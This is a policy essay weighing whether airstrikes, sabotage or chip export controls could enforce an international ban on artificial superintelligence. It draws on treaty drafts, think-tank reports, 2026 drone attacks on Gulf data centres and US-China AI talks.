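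Treaty status was not the main reason those four escaped, either. Washington knew about Israel's and Pakistan's programmes and chose to tolerate them. Article XII would permit but not require an attack in such a case, so a member could still leave a friendly state alone. The article makes no exception for nuclear-armed states, but it omits the warning Yudkowsky thought essential, that members would attack despite a nuclear threat.

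MIRI's drafters expect that governments could shut down data centres without much harm to bystanders, even though many stand near cities. Attacks in 2026 suggest that the harm can spread to customers elsewhere. Three days after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain that provided computing services across the Middle East. The Intercept (2026) describes these as the first deliberate attacks on privately owned data centres. Iran was retaliating for the bombing, not trying to stop an AI project, and a centre used only for training would have fewer outside customers. Under the drafts, members would keep AI chips apart from other computers to make inspection easier, which would also reduce the harm to outside customers.

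### Force without a treaty

Some American analysts have discussed using force against China with no common rule behind it. On 27 August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, a paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at a wide variety of tasks, a lower bar than ASI. The paper recommends a scenario exercise to work out when and how Washington might intervene to keep China from building AGI. It also recommends preparing to steal the technology if China gets it first, and opening diplomatic channels with Beijing.

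According to a South China Morning Post article quoted in ludditus's blog post *Look who wants to start another war!*, Jacob Stokes, the report's author, said at an online event that American agencies should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify espionage and military strikes on Chinese data centres. As reported, he was calling for preparation for a decision, not recommending an attack. The report's executive summary does not mention bombing.

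Even so, the proposal is more openly selective than either draft treaty. CNAS would have the United States pursue advanced AI while planning how it might stop China, whereas MIRI would impose the same ban on both countries. CNAS also weakens the case for bombing by arguing that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power. That makes L much smaller than in Yudkowsky's argument, although the report does count losing control of an AI system among the dangers.

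Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang go further and predict such attacks. According to Delaney's summary in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, they argue that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival alone develops ASI, and will therefore launch cyberattacks on its data centres or even bomb the computing and energy facilities it needs for training. If they are right, the country in the lead, currently the United States, has the most to fear from these attacks.

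## Whether force could reach the states that lead in AI

The United States and China build the most capable AI systems, and both could answer an attack with nuclear weapons. The states that an enforcer could bomb at little risk have few advanced chips and train weaker models or none. Putting rough numbers into the earlier inequality, p × L > C + r × D, gives an estimate of how much of the danger an enforcer could remove by force.

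### Four possible targets

L, the expected loss that an enforcer avoids by stopping a project, is the size of the possible loss multiplied by the chance that the project causes it. Suppose an enforcer counts human extinction as a loss of 50,000 and an American nuclear reply as a loss of 20,000. If it puts the chance of causing extinction at 2 per cent for a leading American or Chinese project, 0.4 per cent for a large project in a Gulf state, and 0.05 per cent for a small state's cluster of a thousand chips, then L is 1,000, 200 and 25 respectively. These numbers are invented, and only their rough proportions matter.

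| Target | Enforcer | p | L | C | r | D | Gain (p × L) | Cost (C + r × D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | China | 0.4 | 1,000 | 50 | 0.1 | 20,000 | 400 | 2,050 |
| China | United States | 0.4 | 1,000 | 50 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 400 | 1,050 |
| Gulf state under American protection | China | 0.8 | 200 | 30 | 0.1 | 5,000 | 160 | 530 |
| Gulf state without that protection | United States and China | 0.8 | 200 | 10 | 0.5 | 40 | 160 | 30 |
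| Small non-party | United States and China | 0.8 | 25 | 10 | 0.5 | 10 | 20 | 15 |

On these numbers, neither superpower would attack the other. The value of p is low for both because each has many data centres, and destroying a few would delay training without ending it. Defences contribute little to this. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) point out in *Superintelligence Strategy* that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, and that building one deep underground could take three to five times as long.

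Whether force could stop AI projects in the Gulf depends on Washington. American companies own large data centres there, and the United States has authorised chip sales to the Saudi company HUMAIN and the Emirati company G42. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) describes the sales as a way to tie the region to American technology instead of Chinese. A Chinese strike would hit American property and possibly American troops. If Washington objected to a project there, it could stop the chip sales or order American companies to shut the project down, and would hardly need to use force. A Gulf state would be safe for as long as Washington found it useful, much as Pakistan was in the 1980s.

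Attacking the small non-party demands little of the attacker but is barely worthwhile. If its cluster is hard to find and p falls to 0.5, the gain drops to 12.5, which is too little to justify the strike. The four targets have a combined L of 2,225, counting the Gulf state once. The worthwhile strikes could remove at most 225 of that, about a tenth, and only 25 if Washington protects the Gulf state.

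Sabotage might work against the states that lead in AI where bombing could not. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a ladder of attacks that starts with espionage and goes on to secret tampering with training data or chips, then open cyberattacks on cooling and power. The higher rungs are physical strikes, which they think are probably unnecessary, and threats against targets unrelated to AI. Training runs are unpredictable enough that a victim may mistake sabotage for an ordinary failure. If secrecy cut r from 0.1 to 0.01 and C to 10, the loss from sabotaging the American project would be 210, less than the gain of 300 when p is 0.3. But Stuxnet did not keep Iran's nuclear programme from growing. Iran also had no nuclear weapons, so the case is weak evidence of how Washington or Beijing would respond on discovering such an attack.

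### If a government believed extinction was at stake

A government that thought AI more dangerous would accept greater risks. If the other numbers stay the same, an American attack on China's leading project becomes worthwhile once the chance of extinction passes about 5 per cent, and a Chinese attack on the American project becomes worthwhile at about 10 per cent. Leaders have accepted the risk of nuclear war for smaller stakes. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites President Kennedy's reported estimate that the Cuban Missile Crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of leading to nuclear war.

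The nuclear record cannot refute this reply, because no government is known to have thought that a rival's first bomb would kill everyone. But it does show alarmed governments holding back when an attack looked dangerous. The United States let the Soviet Union build a bomb, although even Bertrand Russell, a philosopher known for his pacifism, proposed preventive nuclear strikes. Later, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union attacked China. In both cases leaders could tell themselves that the danger might be bearable. That conclusion is easier to reach about AI, because its danger is harder to estimate than a bomb's.

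An enforcer would also have to stop its own AI projects. If the United States destroyed China's data centres while American companies kept training models, it would remove only the danger from Chinese AI and give China a reason to attack American data centres.

Some governments may fear conquest more than extinction. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) lists what a rival would have to believe before it attacked the United States out of that fear: that AI can give one country decisive power over the others, that the United States is on course to get that power, and that it would use it to end the rival's independence. A government that thought each belief had an independent 50% chance of being true would put the chance of all three being true at one in eight. Scholars disagree widely about how likely such a war is, and Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high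 end.

Patell and Guest suggest that Washington could lower the risk by committing in advance not to use AI in this way, but they also explain why rivals would find such a commitment hard to believe. It would have to hold even after AI had made the United States so strong that it could break its word with few consequences. It would also have to outlast the leaders who made it, which the promise to Gaddafi failed to do.

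### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes the best-developed case that the two leading states could restrain themselves without force. The title refers to American proposals for a crash programme to build ASI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project.

Katzke and Futerman start from two assumptions held by those who want to race, that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. If so, rivals have good reason to attack the leading project or steal from it before it finishes. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge could override elections and courts at home. Each government would therefore prefer that nobody built ASI.

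Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back as long as the other does. In the paper's example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability x. It then gets 10x on average by holding back and 2x + (1 − x), or 1 + x, by racing. Holding back is better whenever x is above one in nine, so inspections could be far from perfect and still give each state enough confidence to hold back.

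That result depends heavily on how much a government expects to gain by racing alone. If it values that outcome at 8 instead of 2, x has to exceed one in three. At 12, racing is better whatever the rival does, and inspections cannot help. President Trump's remarks suggest a high figure. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he called the technology "almost completely good" and said the United States was proud to lead the world in it. The argument therefore works only for governments that already accept its premise about the danger.

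Katzke and Futerman doubt that a treaty would need airstrikes, because the prospect of conflict "may be enforcement enough". They do not discuss a third state that refuses to join, but their argument implies that if the United States and China comply out of self-interest, force would be needed only against other states, most of which could do far less damage in return. Finke similarly imagines an agreement between the NATO countries and China, with weaker states outside it under pressure to sign. The great powers would keep to it mainly to protect their reputations.

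The Cold War offers some evidence that leading powers accept limits out of shared interest rather than under threat of force. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences in both the United States and the Soviet Union. Moscow broke it by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk, and Washington protested for years until Moscow agreed to dismantle the radar. Neither side threatened to bomb the other over the treaty. The NPT also rested on a shared interest. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports Boudreaux and colleagues' argument that the NPT became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other's arsenal. An earlier American proposal, the Baruch Plan of 1946, would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. It failed because Moscow thought it would lock in the American lead.

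A ban on ASI would require more of the superpowers than the NPT did. The NPT let them keep their nuclear weapons, but the ban would require the United States and China to give up a technology that their companies are spending heavily to build. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so Beijing could see a freeze as Moscow saw the Baruch Plan, as a way to preserve an American lead. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary halt, arguing that governments will break a treaty not backed by the threat of force.

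Inspection could be another obstacle. Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without exposing military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think this is feasible for ASI, because an ASI project would need enormous data centres and the civilian economy would not yet depend on ASI. They concede it would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or do it with much less computation. Civilian and military AI have also become harder to separate since they wrote. Gupta (2026) reports in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* that in May 2026 the Pentagon finalised agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, to run advanced AI on its classified networks. A treaty would send foreign inspectors to some of the same companies.

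### Control of chips

Chip suppliers can put pressure on states that nobody would dare to bomb, just as sanctions reached North Korea after it had nuclear weapons. Gupta cites an estimate that the United States and China control 90 per cent of the world's computing power. India has nuclear weapons, but they would not keep its AI industry from slowing down if foreign suppliers stopped selling it chips. Its national AI programme runs on more than 38,000 processors, all of them foreign.

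Washington already uses chips this way against China. It restricts sales of advanced chips but licenses some, such as Nvidia's H200. On 16 November 2026 it announced that it would require licences to export advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because Chinese companies had been using data centres abroad. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule exempts companies headquartered in the United States, and that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. This trade dispute has carried far less danger of war than a strike on a Chinese data centre would.

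Export controls on nuclear technology left India short of reactor fuel but did not disarm it. Iran got round them through the Khan network and learned to make its own centrifuges. Chip factories are much harder to copy than centrifuges, so export controls on chips might work for longer. But a reactor needs new fuel regularly, whereas a chip keeps working for years, so cutting off a customer limits how fast its computing power can grow but leaves it the chips it already has. Hendrycks and colleagues propose adding software that reports a chip's location, which would help to detect smuggling.

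Suppliers also make exceptions for friends, as Washington has for HUMAIN and G42. Their enforcement varies with diplomacy too. Head Topics reports that Trump put off tougher limits before visiting China in November, saying, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there."

The greatest weakness of American chip controls is that they slow China and everyone else while American companies go on buying chips. A limit on the United States would have to come from its own government or from an agreement with China. Heavy use of the controls may also weaken them. Balents reports that in June 2026 Washington ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to cut off foreign nationals from its most capable models. European officials took this as a warning about relying on American suppliers, and some customers reportedly moved to openly released Chinese models.

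### No test, and easy copies

The arrival of ASI would have no clear signal like a nuclear test, which shows other governments that a state has a working device. Developers might discover what a model could do only by using it, possibly in secret, and experts could still disagree about the results. An enforcer would not know when its chance to act was about to pass. It might wait too long, or attack on weak evidence as the United States did in Iraq in 2003.

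The order of events also differs. Iraq and Iran could be attacked because they did not yet have nuclear weapons, which might have protected them. The United States and China had nuclear weapons decades before they began training large AI models, so an enforcer could never have attacked their AI programmes without risking nuclear retaliation.

Bombs can destroy chips, but a trained model is a set of files that its owner can store in several countries. Iran would need a lorry to move its most enriched uranium, while a company can send a model over the internet. Spies can also copy a model without the owner losing it, and Katzke and Futerman note that secrets leaked to the Soviet Union even from the Manhattan Project. Because each copy needs chips to run, bombing data centres would limit how many could run at once, but it would not remove the ability to make more copies.

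An enforcer would therefore do best to strike before training ends, but it might have much less warning than the seven years Washington had at Dimona. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, and that the quickest plan for a one-gigawatt centre takes twelve months.

### The March 2026 attacks on data centres

Weaker states can also hit back at an enforcer's AI industry. Iran began drone attacks on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf on 1 March 2026. According to W.Media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*, Amazon said that drones had directly struck two of its centres in the United Arab Emirates, and that another had landed close to a centre in Bahrain and damaged it. Fortune (2026) quoted the company as saying that the strikes had caused structural damage and cut power, and that water used to fight the fires had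 done further harm.

*Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the attacks disrupted services including banking, payments, ride sharing and food delivery. It adds that the American military ran an unclassified version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, on Amazon's cloud, but did not disclose whether the strikes affected its work. The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* reports that drones disrupted Amazon's services in Bahrain again later that month. Iran also named 18 technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, as legitimate military targets, claiming they contributed to the war against it. Gupta thinks that claim is legally arguable.

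The attacks did not stop the war, and there is no sign that Washington had expected them before it began. A future enforcer will have to include such attacks in D. In the table, the strike on the small non-party has a gain of 20 and a cost of 15. If that state had drones within range of an ally's data centres, and D rose from 10 to 40, the cost would rise to 30 and exceed the gain. Drones could then give a small state some of the protection that artillery near Seoul gave North Korea, though governments will probably risk damaged buildings more readily than dead civilians.

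Range limits this threat. Balents counts more than 300 data centres in three counties of northern Virginia, the densest concentration in the world, and drones launched from Iran could not reach them. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. That would also make bombing them politically easier.

### The objection that enforcement would be domination

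A small state might object to this kind of enforcement even if nobody ever bombed it. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that one party dominates another if it has uncontrolled power to interfere arbitrarily in the other's life, even if it never uses that power. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applies the idea to AI governance by asking whether people affected by a decision can challenge, review and override it. MIRI's version of the treaty would fail that test for most of the world, because only the United States and China would have a vote. A state outside the treaty would have even less say and could still face attack.

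Hatz reports that critics say plans relying on a club of technologically advanced states would deepen global inequality, as the nuclear rules did. Hendrycks and colleagues build an unequal standard into their strategy. They propose that the superpowers deter one another and that nations keep AI chips from terrorist groups and "small pariah states," but they do not say who would decide which states are pariahs.

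The complaint about unequal enforcement is stronger for AI than for nuclear weapons in one respect. Pakistan and North Korea built the bombs that worried their neighbours, whereas American and Chinese companies are creating most of the danger that an ASI treaty would address. If the treaty's enforcers bombed a small country's computing cluster while those companies kept training their models, they would be punishing a state that had contributed almost nothing to the problem.

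Defenders of a ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI) can reply that small states already face a danger they did not choose. If one country built and controlled ASI, it could dominate all the others, and they would have no recourse. A ban that bound the United States and China would protect small states from this, and they might reasonably accept inspections in return. This is a good argument if both leaders comply, but no one else could force them to. If they broke the ban, small states would be subject to its enforcement and still be exposed to the danger from ASI.

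Treaty writers could reduce the domination without giving up enforcement. They could give other members votes, let an accused state answer the evidence before any strike outside an emergency, and make an attacker pay compensation if it was wrong. The IAEA's Board, where no member has a veto, is a partial model. Each change would slow enforcement or weaken the great powers' control, which would make those powers less likely to sign.

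### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have so far agreed mainly to talk about AI. On 25 September 2026, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and Beijing's announcement calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both announcements promise a direct channel for reporting AI incidents (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

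In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aims of the new AI dialogue between the United States and China. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to warn each other promptly of serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he also said neither side should have illusions about their differences.

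Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military actions (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). VOA reported that no written statement from the meeting included this. Global Times, a Chinese state outlet, reported that Xi urged both countries to keep AI under human control, but did not mention the military (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). The dispute over chips continued, and Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

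The terms the two governments have described do not limit how capable a system either may build, provide for inspections, or deal with third states. The incident channel resembles the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, the year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. They opened the NPT for signature five years later, so a modest agreement to communicate can precede a larger one. But by then both superpowers wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, whereas Trump says he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.
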